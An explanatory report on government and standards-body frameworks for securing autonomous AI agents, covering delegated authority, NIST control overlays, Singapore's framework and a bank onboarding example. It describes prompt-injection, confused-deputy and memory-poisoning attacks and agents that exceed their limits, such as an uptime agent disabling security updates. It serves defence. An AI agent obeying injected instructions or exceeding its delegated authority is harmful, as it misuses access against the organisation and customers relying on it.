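# Government frameworks for securing autonomous AI agents from design to operation

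## What AI agents are and how authority is delegated to them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal through tools, with limited human direction. While a chatbot returns text for a person to act on, an agent can send an email, make a payment or change a database entry itself. Businesses use agents to write code, handle customer requests and automate office work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also describes growing use in critical infrastructure and defence. An agent acts with access that somebody has granted it, so an error or an attack can lose money or delete records. Governments have issued security guidance for AI systems for several years and, since late 2025, for agents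 in particular. No single document yet covers every stage of an agent's life and every setting in which it runs.

Definitions of AI agents differ in detail, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical guidelines, defined an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", the code around the model that gives it tools. NIST limited its questions to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, which excludes chatbots and simple document retrieval. This limit is sensible, though an agent that makes no such changes can still leak the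 data it reads.

### The parts of an agent

IMDA lists eight parts of an AI agent. The model, usually a large language model, interprets the request and produces the next step. Instructions are natural-language text that sets the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Planning is the model's trained ability to output a series of steps for a task. Tools are the programs the agent uses to act, for example by writing to a file or carrying out a transaction. Protocols are shared formats for messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to each other. The remaining parts are controls (access permissions, automatic guardrails, human approvals) and logging. IMDA added these two in the May 2026 revision, which drew on feedback from more than 60 companies.

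Two agents with the same model can pose very different risks, and IMDA distinguishes two reasons. An agent's *action-space* is what it can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Its *autonomy* is how much it decides for itself about reaching its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent with read-only access to one database cannot alter anything even if it chooses how to search, while an agent that follows a fixed procedure may be able to move money. People may review every action, approve only significant steps such as a database write, or step in only for critical ones such as a payment above a set amount. With the least involvement, the agent runs without approval and people audit its actions afterwards, if at all.

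Suppose an employee of a utility company asks an agent to update a customer's billing address from a form that the customer has emailed. The scaffolding software first assembles one text from the standing instructions, the employee's request, anything relevant from memory, and a description of each available tool. It passes this text to the model, which outputs a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool (here, a mailbox search) and the values to give it. Nothing has happened outside the agent yet. The scaffolding software then reads the call, checks that the agent may use that tool, and runs the search under a credential such as a key or token. It adds the customer's email to the text and sends it all back to the model.

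As the loop repeats, the model outputs a call to look up the account, then a call to write the new address. Before the write goes through, the software may check it against a rule or hold it until the employee approves. The database checks the credential, changes the record and returns a confirmation. The software logs the call, and the model outputs a message that the job is done.

Much of the later argument about agent security depends on two details of this loop. First, the customer's email and the company's instructions reach the model in the same body of text, and nothing in that format guarantees that the model will treat the email only as information. Second, every action has to pass through ordinary software between the model and the tool, and a check there can permit or block the action whatever the model outputs. This *enforcement outside the model* works even when the model has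 gone wrong, provided that somebody has written the right rule.

### Delegated authority

The agent in the example changed the customer database without the employee opening it. It acted under *delegated authority*, which is permission that a person or organisation gives an agent to act on its behalf. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, treat this permission as a boundary that developers should write down before they build. The boundary covers what the agent may do, to which resources, under whose authority, and when control returns to a human. They argue that teams currently bury these decisions in prompts and tool settings.

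Arora and colleagues' main example is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. It may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists without review. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order, regardless of what anyone tells it. The policy also sets stop conditions, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, because an agent without them can keep trying indefinitely. The scheme, developed in consultation with two senior practitioners, is a good inventory of what a delegation has to settle. It has not been tested on a working system, so it does not yet show that written policies work in practice.

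When people use ordinary software, they choose each action it takes for them, such as changing an address. An agent receives a goal, and its model works out the steps while the task runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that identical prompts can produce different actions, because model output is partly random and the surrounding information changes. Whoever grants an agent access therefore cannot list in advance everything it will do with that access. The agencies give the example of an agent that is given the goal of maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots, a step its operator would have refused.

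An agent can also work faster than people can monitor it, so a mistake or an attack may be complete before anyone looks. A clerk who alters the wrong records does it one record at a time, so a colleague may notice before the clerk finishes.

A *delegation chain* is the sequence by which authority passes from a person to an agent and on to further agents or tools. In the hospital example, a coordinating agent divides the job among three sub-agents. One reconciles medication data from health and pharmacy records, another handles insurers' portals and outpatient bookings, and a third drafts the patient's instructions. IMDA notes that dividing work this way has a security advantage because an organisation can scope each agent's tools and permissions separately. The sub-agent that deals with insurers, for example, does not need permission to write to the pharmacy record. But someone has to decide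 how much authority each sub-agent receives, and some agents create sub-agents mid-task without their operators seeing it. If the outcome is wrong, investigators may have to reconstruct the cause from fragments of several logs.

### How delegated authority goes wrong

In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker places instructions in text that an agent reads to make the agent follow them. For instance, commands in a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors the inbox to download malware, without any employee clicking on anything.

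*Least privilege* is the rule that an agent gets only the access its present task requires. A calendar bot breaks this rule if it can read everybody's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. The rule is much older than AI agents, but it is difficult to apply to them because their needs change from step to step, while organisations often set permissions broadly at the start and do not revisit them.

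A *confused deputy* is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection. Prompt injection is one way to cause this kind of misuse, and least privilege limits the damage.

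Agents can cause harm without an attacker, and NIST's list of their security risks includes models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaches its operator's limits. The uptime agent's behaviour would be a control incident if its operator had forbidden changes to the update settings.

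### The lifecycle and the settings

An agent's *lifecycle* runs through design, development, deployment, operation and retirement. Designers first decide whether to build an agent at all. In their second example, a tool that comments on programmers' code changes, Arora and colleagues decide against an agent because the steps are predictable and a simpler system would do. If designers do choose an agent, they settle its permissions, its identity and the points at which a human can intervene. During development, engineers build and harden the system. They check components from outside suppliers and test the agent by attacking it in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage.

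Deployment connects the agent to real systems and data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying in phases, starting with narrow access and expanding it as experience accumulates. During operation, staff monitor the agent, review its privileges and approve high-impact actions. A new version of the underlying model can also change the agent's behaviour during this stage, even if its permissions stay the same, so Arora and colleagues want the agent's limits tested again after each upgrade.

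Retirement gets the least attention. The joint guidance has chapters on design, development, deployment and operation, but none on retirement. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2026) does include a "secure end of life" phase in its standard for AI systems generally. According to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, that phase covers the secure disposal or transfer of models, datasets and configuration. A retired agent can also leave behind working credentials, stored memory and other agents that still rely on it.

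Where an agent runs determines who can apply these measures. A cloud agent runs on a provider's servers, and customers reach it over a network. The provider controls the model and the scaffolding software, and often decides which logs the customer can see. The customer decides which accounts and data to connect, and neither party has complete information about the agent.

An *endpoint* is a user's own device, such as a laptop, on which an agent may run or act. The agent may be able to access anything the user can access there, including private files and websites where the user is logged in. Computer-use agents, which scroll, click and type as a person would, have the broadest access. IMDA notes that they can take any action a human can take with a computer and browser, without needing a purpose-built tool for each.

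An *in-house agent* is one that an organisation builds or hosts itself. The organisation can inspect and restrict far more of the system than a cloud customer can, but it also takes on the work of testing, patching and keeping logs. The settings can overlap, since an in-house agent may send its text to a model in the cloud, and a cloud agent may act on a laptop. NIST allows for this in its request by asking where an agent's components are located, whether on premises, in the cloud or "at the edge", meaning on devices near where data originates.

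### Guidance, standards, catalogues and laws

The weight of a document about agent security depends on who issued it. Guidance is advice from a government agency, and an organisation can ignore it without breaking any rule. One example is the joint guidance, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May 2026. Another is IMDA's framework, which a Singaporean minister launched at Davos in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

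A standard is a set of requirements, adopted by a recognised standards body, that buyers and auditors can check a product against. Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. ETSI, one of three standards bodies recognised by the European Union, has more than 900 member organisations, including companies, universities and public bodies. Its standard EN 304 223 sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems. Standards often start as guidance, and this one builds on UK and US guidelines for secure AI development and on a British code of practice, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

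NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a control catalogue, a reference list of safeguards from which an organisation selects the ones its systems need. It covers information systems of every kind. A *control overlay* selects and adapts controls from such a catalogue for one kind of system. NIST is preparing overlays for five uses of AI under the title *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. One deals with single agents and another with groups of agents.

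A law binds those it covers, and courts or regulators can enforce it. Legislatures pass statutes, and regulators may issue binding rules under them. The US president directs federal agencies through executive orders, which rank below statutes and cannot change them.

NIST's overlay project takes its odd title from one such order, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 "to replace the term" artificial intelligence, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies now have to write "super intelligence", or SI, in new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, and that SI covers exactly what federal law already defines as AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*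 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

For readers of federal documents, the change mostly affects titles. On 20 October NIST renamed its project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), but did not change earlier publications. Both names refer to the same work, and an "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent.

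## The view that existing cybersecurity frameworks should be extended

People who want governments to extend their existing cybersecurity frameworks point out that AI agents are software. Agents run on servers, sign in to accounts and send requests across networks, so security teams already know many of the ways they can fail, such as a stolen token, an unpatched library or an account with too much access. Supporters of this view would keep the control catalogues, risk frameworks and audits that organisations already use, and add what is specific to agents. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, took this position in comments summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. It regards agentic AI as an evolution of AI and wants new work to deal only with what makes agents different.

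The argument is strongest for US federal agencies. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires them to run security programmes. For each system, staff choose controls from SP 800-53, assessors test whether those controls work, and a senior official decides whether the system may operate. An agency introducing an agent like the one that updates billing addresses would already restrict access to the customer database, log changes to it and patch its server, so the agent would be the only new component.

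A separate regime for agents would need its own inventory, assessments and incident procedure, and it would cover databases that existing frameworks already cover. Where the two sets of rules differed, somebody would have to decide which one governed. Attacks could also cross both regimes. An attack that begins with a phishing email and ends with an agent making a payment passes through the mail server, the agent and the finance system, and two teams following separate rules could each see only part of it.

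According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), practitioners consulted on a cybersecurity profile for AI felt strongly that the agency should build on what exists rather than create something new.

### The 2026 request for information

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST published the request, which had five groups of questions, on 8 January and took comments until 9 March.

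The group on threats covers how risks to agents differ from risks to ordinary software, and how they vary with the model, the tools and where the agent runs. Under security practices, NIST asked which controls work, how mature they are and how operators should patch an agent. The questions on assessment cover finding weaknesses before release, detecting incidents afterwards, and what information a model's developer should give companies building agents on it. Another group covers deployment environments, including ways to limit an agent's access and undo its actions. The last group covers research, government help and other countries' approaches.

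NIST's request leaned towards extending existing frameworks. The agency listed six of its own publications as relevant, including SP 800-53, and asked which existing guidelines mattered most and where established practice might not suit agents. Respondents could argue for a separate framework, but NIST did not ask them to design one.

More than 930 organisations and individuals commented, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive filings and found that extending existing frameworks was the most common position. They name Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi among its supporters, along with two trade associations (the Information Technology Industry Council and USTelecom) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. These filers want NIST to add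 agent-specific material to SP 800-53, its Cybersecurity Framework, its AI Risk Management Framework and its guidance on secure software development. Cybersecurity Dive reported that TechNet, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute also asked NIST to put agent guidance into existing publications.

Many of these filers have a financial interest in extending the current frameworks. Banks and large technology companies have already paid to fit their systems to these frameworks, and a new one would cost them more. Their view may still be right, and a university research centre without that incentive reached the same conclusion. However, the count includes only the views of those who chose to file.

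In May 2026 CAISI staff published their own summary as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They found wide agreement among commenters that agents present novel security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still matter but will need to be adapted to deal with agents satisfactorily. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

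Supporters of extension do not generally deny that agents are different. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that filers treated agents as a separate category from both traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine delegated authority and lasting memory with unpredictable reasoning and rapid action over many steps. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NIST that access control and monitoring are long-standing concerns, but that organisations using agents must trust a system's judgment as well as its execution. Hardly anyone, then, disputes that new material is needed, but people disagree about how much can be added to an existing framework. The word "adaptation" hides this disagreement because it can mean either adding a clarifying note or rewriting a definition.

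### How an overlay adapts a control

A control overlay is the main tool for extending SP 800-53 to cover new material. The catalogue's fifth revision, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), contains controls that organisations can customise, many of them by filling in blanks such as how often to review an account. Someone writing an overlay explains how each chosen control applies to the system in question, fills in some of the blanks and adds requirements where necessary. Assessors who know the catalogue can then check the result using their usual methods.

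NIST has not published an overlay for agents, but the billing-address agent can illustrate what one might contain.

The access control AC-6, least privilege, limits users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. An agent is such a process, so the control already applies to it. The difficulty is that an agent's task lasts a few minutes, whereas a clerk's tasks come with the job and the clerk's access may stay the same for years. An overlay could therefore specify that organisations grant agents access for each request. For example, an agent could be allowed to read an email from one customer and change the address field in that customer's account, then lose both permissions when the job ended.

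NIST's optional enhancements to AC-6 include AC-6(8), under which an organisation lists software that must not run with higher privileges than the person using it. An overlay could list "the agent and any sub-agent it creates". If an employee may not change a customer's bank details, an agent working for that employee could not change them either, so an attacker would gain less by tricking the agent into misusing its privileges (a "confused deputy" attack).

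An assessor can test this in the ordinary way, by inspecting the agent's credential and trying to alter a second account with it. Setting it up is harder, because software has to work out from the employee's request which account and field the job involves before the model has done anything. BSA, a software trade association, told NIST that agents switch between tools in ways that make fixed policies difficult to enforce, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

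Even a perfect version of AC-6, the least-privilege control, would limit which records the agent can damage but could not distinguish a genuine request from a false one. If a fraudster sent the email, the agent may write the fraudster's address into the right field of the right account without exceeding its permissions. A clerk could fall for the same email, so part of this problem predates AI agents.

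The audit control AU-3 requires each log entry to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or systems involved. A conventional entry for the address change could meet every requirement by recording that the billing agent's account successfully updated a certain customer record at 10:42. But an investigator reading it would still not know which employee asked for the change, what the agent had read beforehand, or whether anyone approved it.

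AU-3(1) lets an organisation specify additional information for its logs, and an overlay could use it to close most of this gap. The extra items might be:

- the person who delegated the task, and an identifier for the original request that every sub-agent repeats in its own log
- the version of the model
- the tool call, with the values the model supplied
- a pointer to each document the model had read
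- the name of anyone who approved the write

The added detail conflicts with another part of the same control, AU-3(3), under which organisations limit the personal information in their audit records. A customer's email can contain a lot of that information. An overlay would have to reconcile the two, perhaps by keeping the text in a separate store that few people can open. Even the fuller record would show what the model read and did, but not fully why it took one step rather than another.

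AC-6 and AU-3 both apply to agents with little adjustment, which supports the case for extension. Other parts of the catalogue fit less well. Its closest control to a defence against prompt injection is SI-10, which requires organisations to check that inputs have a valid format and acceptable content. That works for a date or an account number, but an email is free text, and a sentence in it can pass any format check and still act on the model as a command. An overlay can include a warning about this and refer to other safeguards, but it is then adding new security methods rather than interpreting existing ones.

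### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST began work on AI overlays before it issued the request for information. NIST (2025) released a concept paper on 14 August 2025, with a proposed action plan and a Slack channel where anyone could contribute. Besides the two agent overlays, the paper proposed others for generative AI, predictive AI and AI developers. According to the trade outlet DHInsights, the paper's examples of single agents were enterprise copilots and coding assistants, and it described multi-agent systems as still early in adoption. Because the overlays were meant to extend an organisation's existing baseline controls, an organisation with weak basic security would get little from them.

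NIST posted the first detailed text, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, on 8 January 2026. Predictive AI includes systems that score credit applications or screen CVs. The agency asked for comments by 13 February so that it could consider them for a first public draft. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for a 5 May online meeting about the AI cybersecurity profile, included an update on the overlay project.

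On 2 December 2026, six weeks after the renaming to COSIS, the project page still offered only the predictive AI outline. More than fifteen months after the concept paper, neither the single-agent overlay nor the multi-agent overlay had a public draft. An agency that deploys an agent now has to work out adaptations like those to AC-6 and AU-3 itself, and two agencies may well adapt the controls differently.

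This delay weakens the practical case for extension. Existing frameworks are attractive partly because they are ready to use, but the parts needed to apply them to agents are missing. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition itself warned NIST that frameworks with infrequent updates will struggle to keep pace with agents. A new framework, however, would need much the same drafting and consultation, and would start with less already in place.

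Work to extend the frameworks has moved faster on incidents, where existing definitions fit agents badly. Under FISMA, an incident is an event that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or one that breaks a law or a security policy. An agent that uses valid credentials to delete records, in a way no policy foresaw, may meet neither condition. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the FISMA definition and the agency's incident response guide, SP 800-61, do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

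In October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It builds explicitly on SP 800-61 and the Cybersecurity Framework, and adds a definition of control incidents that covers breaches of implicit as well as explicit limits. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work. So the agencies extended an existing framework within months when the subject was narrow and the gap was plain.

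### What the general baselines cover

Until the agent overlays appear, organisations have to rely on documents about the security of AI in general. The oldest of the main ones is *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It is written for providers of AI systems, and its four parts cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Much of the content is ordinary good practice applied to AI, such as checking suppliers, protecting models, testing before release and keeping logs.

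The guidelines came out before agents were in wide use, but one of their provisions applies to agents. If an AI component needs to trigger actions, such as amending files, the provider should restrict the possible actions and, if necessary, add fail-safes that do not use AI. These limits would be enforced outside the model. The guidelines also mention prompt injection and advise least privilege. They do not cover whose authority a component uses when it acts for somebody, which actions need approval, or how much authority it may pass to another agent.

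They also put most of the responsibility on providers, because users often cannot see or assess the risks in a system they have bought. This was reasonable for AI that returned text or predictions. With an agent, the customer makes some of the most important security decisions by choosing what to connect it to.

#### The Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is broader than SP 800-53. It lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A "community profile" applies those outcomes to a particular sector or technology. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, IR 8596) is a preliminary draft of such a profile for AI. For each outcome, it covers three areas: securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for cyber defence,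 and resisting attackers who use AI. Agent security falls mainly in the first area, so much of the document concerns other matters.

The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one early complaint from security professionals was the lack of guidance for delegation chains, in which one AI directs another or an agent uses other AI tools. NIST responded by giving half of its meeting on 5 May to agents. The other half covered zero trust, in which systems check every request, including those from users and devices inside the network. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026.

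The draft's phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" is central to the argument over extension. The drafters used it where they saw nothing special about AI. For example, NIST says that encrypting a model's stored weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is no different from encrypting any other stored data. Critics replied that the phrase appears often and can obscure what AI systems need. Their suggestions included minimum standards for activity data, for policies on agents' privileges and for tests that a system has recovered properly after an incident. Other commenters feared that a vague reference to standard practice would create a second set of expectations alongside the rules they already follow.

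NIST's preferred replacement is a plain statement that it identified no considerations specific to AI. This is clearer, but NIST also preferred a shorter definition to one that would have usefully reminded organisations to apply their usual safeguards to the "output and action channels" of AI components. An agent's action channel is the route by which a tool call reaches, for example, a customer database, and the longer wording would have directed security staff to it.

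The agency also proposed dropping the draft's priority ratings, which ranked each outcome from 1 to 3. It argued that priorities differ between organisations such as hospitals and retailers, and that the ratings would soon go out of date. Both reasons are sound, but without ratings, an organisation about to deploy its first agent gets a long list of outcomes and no advice on which to work on first.

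#### The European standard in Irish practice

*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, issued in 2026 by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), turns the European standard EN 304 223 into advice for public bodies. It condenses the subject into seven principles across five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle comes with questions that a public body can ask itself. The guidance is advisory, and organisations that want formal conformance have to use the ETSI documents.

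NCSC-IE makes a good practical case for extension. It observes that many of the recommended actions are existing controls, and that the benefit comes from applying them consistently throughout an AI system's life. It links its advice to CyFun, the general cybersecurity framework it already recommends to Irish public bodies. A small agency with no AI specialists can therefore start with the people and procedures it already has.

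The end-of-life phase is the most useful part for agents. It includes revoking the system's credentials, service accounts and plugin registrations; disposing of stored prompts and the databases a model retrieves information from; and confirming that suppliers have deleted their copies. These steps would deal with most of what a retired agent can leave behind, but they do not cover other agents that still depend on it or authority it has passed on to them.

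Other questions in the guidance also apply to agents, such as whether trained staff have the power to override the system's decisions and whether anyone has tested the shutdown mechanism. But these questions are about AI systems in general, so an operator would still have to decide which actions an agent may take alone and how to limit its permissions for each task.

The two worked examples in the advice are far from autonomous agents. In the first, a department of about 500 staff adopts a browser-based assistant that can see only what users paste or upload, not mailboxes, calendars or shared files. In the second, a department that handles several hundred thousand enquiries a year builds a chatbot for the public and a version for its caseworkers. The chatbot gives information and directs people to the right process, and its designers have ruled out letting it decide eligibility. Neither system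 changes records, sends messages on someone's behalf or hands work to another agent.

Some of the safeguards in these examples depend on that. In the first, NCSC-IE recognises that a document from outside may carry a prompt injection in hidden text or metadata, and the department tells staff to upload only documents they have inspected in full. This may work when an employee picks one file at a time. But an agent that processes incoming email will usually read a message before any employee has seen it, so the department would need a different safeguard.

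## The view that agents need a framework of their own

People who want a separate framework for agents think that many older security rules, like the Irish one about inspecting documents before upload, rest on assumptions that don't hold for agents. Annotating an existing catalogue one control at a time could leave those assumptions in place, so they would rather start from how an agent works and then choose the controls.

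### Assumptions that agents break

Security assessors generally assume that a system will behave after release as it did in testing. They try a forbidden action and, if the system refuses, record that the control works. An agent's model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse again. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden step in one in 1,000 runs. A tester who runs it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while an operator who runs it 10,000 times a month should expect about ten forbidden steps. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs, and has to start again when the model changes.

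Access control assumes that whoever uses a permission also decides how to use it. An employer can treat a refund issued by a clerk as the clerk's decision and ask for the reasons. But if an agent issues the refund, the employee who set its goal may never have considered that customer, and the model that picked the customer cannot bear responsibility. The permission still limits what the agent can do, but it no longer shows whose decision it was.

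Older frameworks also assume that a system's behaviour depends on its code and settings, so they require staff to approve and record changes to both. But the behaviour of an agent with lasting memory can change when neither has. In March, it might read a message from a supplier saying that the supplier's invoices need no second check, and save this as a note. In June, it might pay a false invoice because of that note. Its code, model and permissions would still be the ones the organisation approved. Restarting the server would not remove the note, and restoring a backup might bring it back after staff had deleted it.

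Finally, assessors tend to judge actions one at a time, whereas agents chain them together. An agent may have permission to read a confidential price list, to summarise documents and to email suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but using them in that order leaks the prices. Ordinary mistakes also build up over a chain. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

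Security teams can partly address each of these problems by running more tests, recording who delegated what, reviewing stored notes and blocking risky combinations of tools. Supporters of a separate framework reply that the problems occur together. Someone investigating the false invoice will find no change to the code and no employee who chose to pay it. Running the task again may not reproduce the payment, because the model's output can vary. The cause is a note from three months earlier, which a review of the June session alone would miss.

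A sceptic can answer that employees are unpredictable too. They remember what suppliers tell them, use authority their employer has delegated, and carry out long chains of actions. Organisations manage this with spending limits, audits and separation of duties, the rule that no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. SP 800-53, the US control catalogue, already includes that rule. This is a good objection, and it shows that agent governance does not have to start from nothing.

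But these controls also rely on facts about people. A dishonest clerk works slowly, fears dismissal and has to persuade a colleague to join in the fraud. Two agents built on the same model may accept the same false message, so a second agent's check adds less protection than a second person's would. An organisation that applied its staff rules to agents would have to work out which rules still worked.

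### Singapore's governance framework

Singapore has gone furthest in writing separate documents for agents. IMDA's framework covers governance in general, and a document from the country's cyber security agency deals with attacks. Both are advisory. IMDA's framework has four "core dimensions", according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the first is assessing and bounding the risks.

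IMDA wants organisations to assess an agent's risks before they build anything. They first judge how bad a mistake could be, which depends on how much error the task can tolerate, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. They then judge how likely a mistake is, based on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside data. The result helps them decide whether the task suits an agent.

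Organizations that decide to go ahead with an agent set limits on it at the planning stage. IMDA's suggestions include giving the agent only the tools it needs, having it follow a set procedure where the task allows one, running it in a restricted environment and preparing a way to take it offline. IMDA also wants each agent to have an identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

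An agent that handles refunds for a shop poses little risk beyond privacy when it reads order histories, but its payments are hard to undo. The shop could cap each refund, or hold refunds for a day so that staff can cancel them. Either measure would reduce the harm from an error without making the model more reliable, and the shop can choose them before it has any test results. This is the most convincing part of the framework because it limits the harm from unpredictable choices.

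The second dimension is human accountability. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. Inside an organisation, IMDA divides the work among four groups. Senior decision-makers set goals and permitted uses, product teams design and test the agent, cyber security staff protect it, and users follow the rules for using it. Outside the organisation, contracts with model developers and tool suppliers should settle who handles what.

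IMDA also wants people to approve certain actions in advance. These include high-stakes steps, such as changing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as making a payment or permanently deleting a file. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a request for approval. People tend to trust automated output too readily (automation bias) and may tire of approving requests, so IMDA recommends training the approvers and auditing whether their oversight still works.

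Assigning responsibility in this way solves only part of the delegation problem. After a bad refund, the shop would know which manager has to answer for the agent, but that manager did not choose the refund and may not have had the information or time to prevent it. Being accountable does give the manager a reason to set sensible limits beforehand, which probably matters more than whom the shop blames later. Contracts and existing law, not advisory guidance, settle who pays the customer's losses.

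The third dimension is technical controls. During development, engineers can have the agent check its plan against the user's instructions, make tools accept only strictly formatted inputs, and restrict the servers the agent may connect to. Before release, they test whether the agent completes tasks, follows policies and calls the right tools. Because agents can make unpredictable choices, IMDA wants them to repeat the tests and examine whole workflows as well as single outputs. After release, the organisation expands use gradually and monitors the agent.

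The last dimension concerns the people who use agents. IMDA distinguishes those who only deal with an agent, such as a shop's customers, from those who build one into their own work. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that customers need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what its limits are, and how to reach a human. Employees who work with agents need training. IMDA also worries that employees will lose basic skills once agents do the routine work. This matters for security because employees without those skills are less able to spot an agent's errors.

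The May revision, version 1.5, kept this structure. Baker McKenzie reports that it added best practices and real case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias. A framework based on general principles gives organisations little help with these subjects. According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the purpose was to show organisations how others had applied the recommendations.

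The case studies make the framework easier to use, but they are weak evidence that it works. They describe how organisations applied the advice but do not compare them with organisations that did not. Organisations also have little reason to volunteer their failures, particularly as IMDA acknowledges contributors by name. Rajah & Tann discloses that its head of technology contributed some of the additions, and the firm advises companies on the same framework.

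### The Cyber Security Agency's addendum

IMDA deals with errors, unfairness and misuse as well as attacks. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's addendum to its October 2024 guidelines on AI systems, covers only security. It is for "system owners", the organisations responsible for a system. The first part explains how to identify and assess an agent's risks from its capabilities. The second lists practical controls across the lifecycle, with example cases at different levels of autonomy.

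The risk assessment relies on mapping the agent's workflow. The owner lists what the agent reads, which tools it calls and what those tools can change, then looks for points where an attacker could get in. Security teams have long drawn similar diagrams for ordinary software, but there the code fixes the routes between components, whereas an agent's model can choose them as it goes. If any tool's output can feed into any other tool, an agent with five tools has 20 possible links between tools, and one with 20 tools has 380. The owner therefore has to map what the agent could do, which may be far more than it usually does. If the agent can find new tools during a task, the map will be incomplete.

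#### One case through every stage

Automated client onboarding is one of the agency's examples. A bank might apply the method to an agent that opens accounts for small businesses. The agent would read each application and its supporting documents, look up the company in a public register, check the owners against sanctions lists, assign a risk rating and open the account.

At the design stage, the bank maps this workflow. Outside text enters through the application, the documents and the register, where companies may have written their own descriptions. The consequential actions are rating the company's risk and opening the account. In one dangerous route, a fraudster hides an instruction in a document, the model follows it and rates the company as low risk, and the agent opens the account. A second route runs through the agent's memory, if something it saved from one application affects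 how it treats the next.

The bank can block much of this before anyone writes code. It has ordinary software run the sanctions check and send the result straight to the accounts system, so the model cannot alter it. It clears the agent's memory after each application. It lets the agent open accounts only for companies with simple ownership, and sends all other applications to staff.

In development, engineers build the tools to match. The sanctions tool, for example, accepts only a name and a date of birth. The engineers also check the supplier of the software that reads scanned documents. Then they test the agent on forged applications that contain hidden instructions. They run each one many times, because a single correct rating would show very little, and record how often the rating changes.

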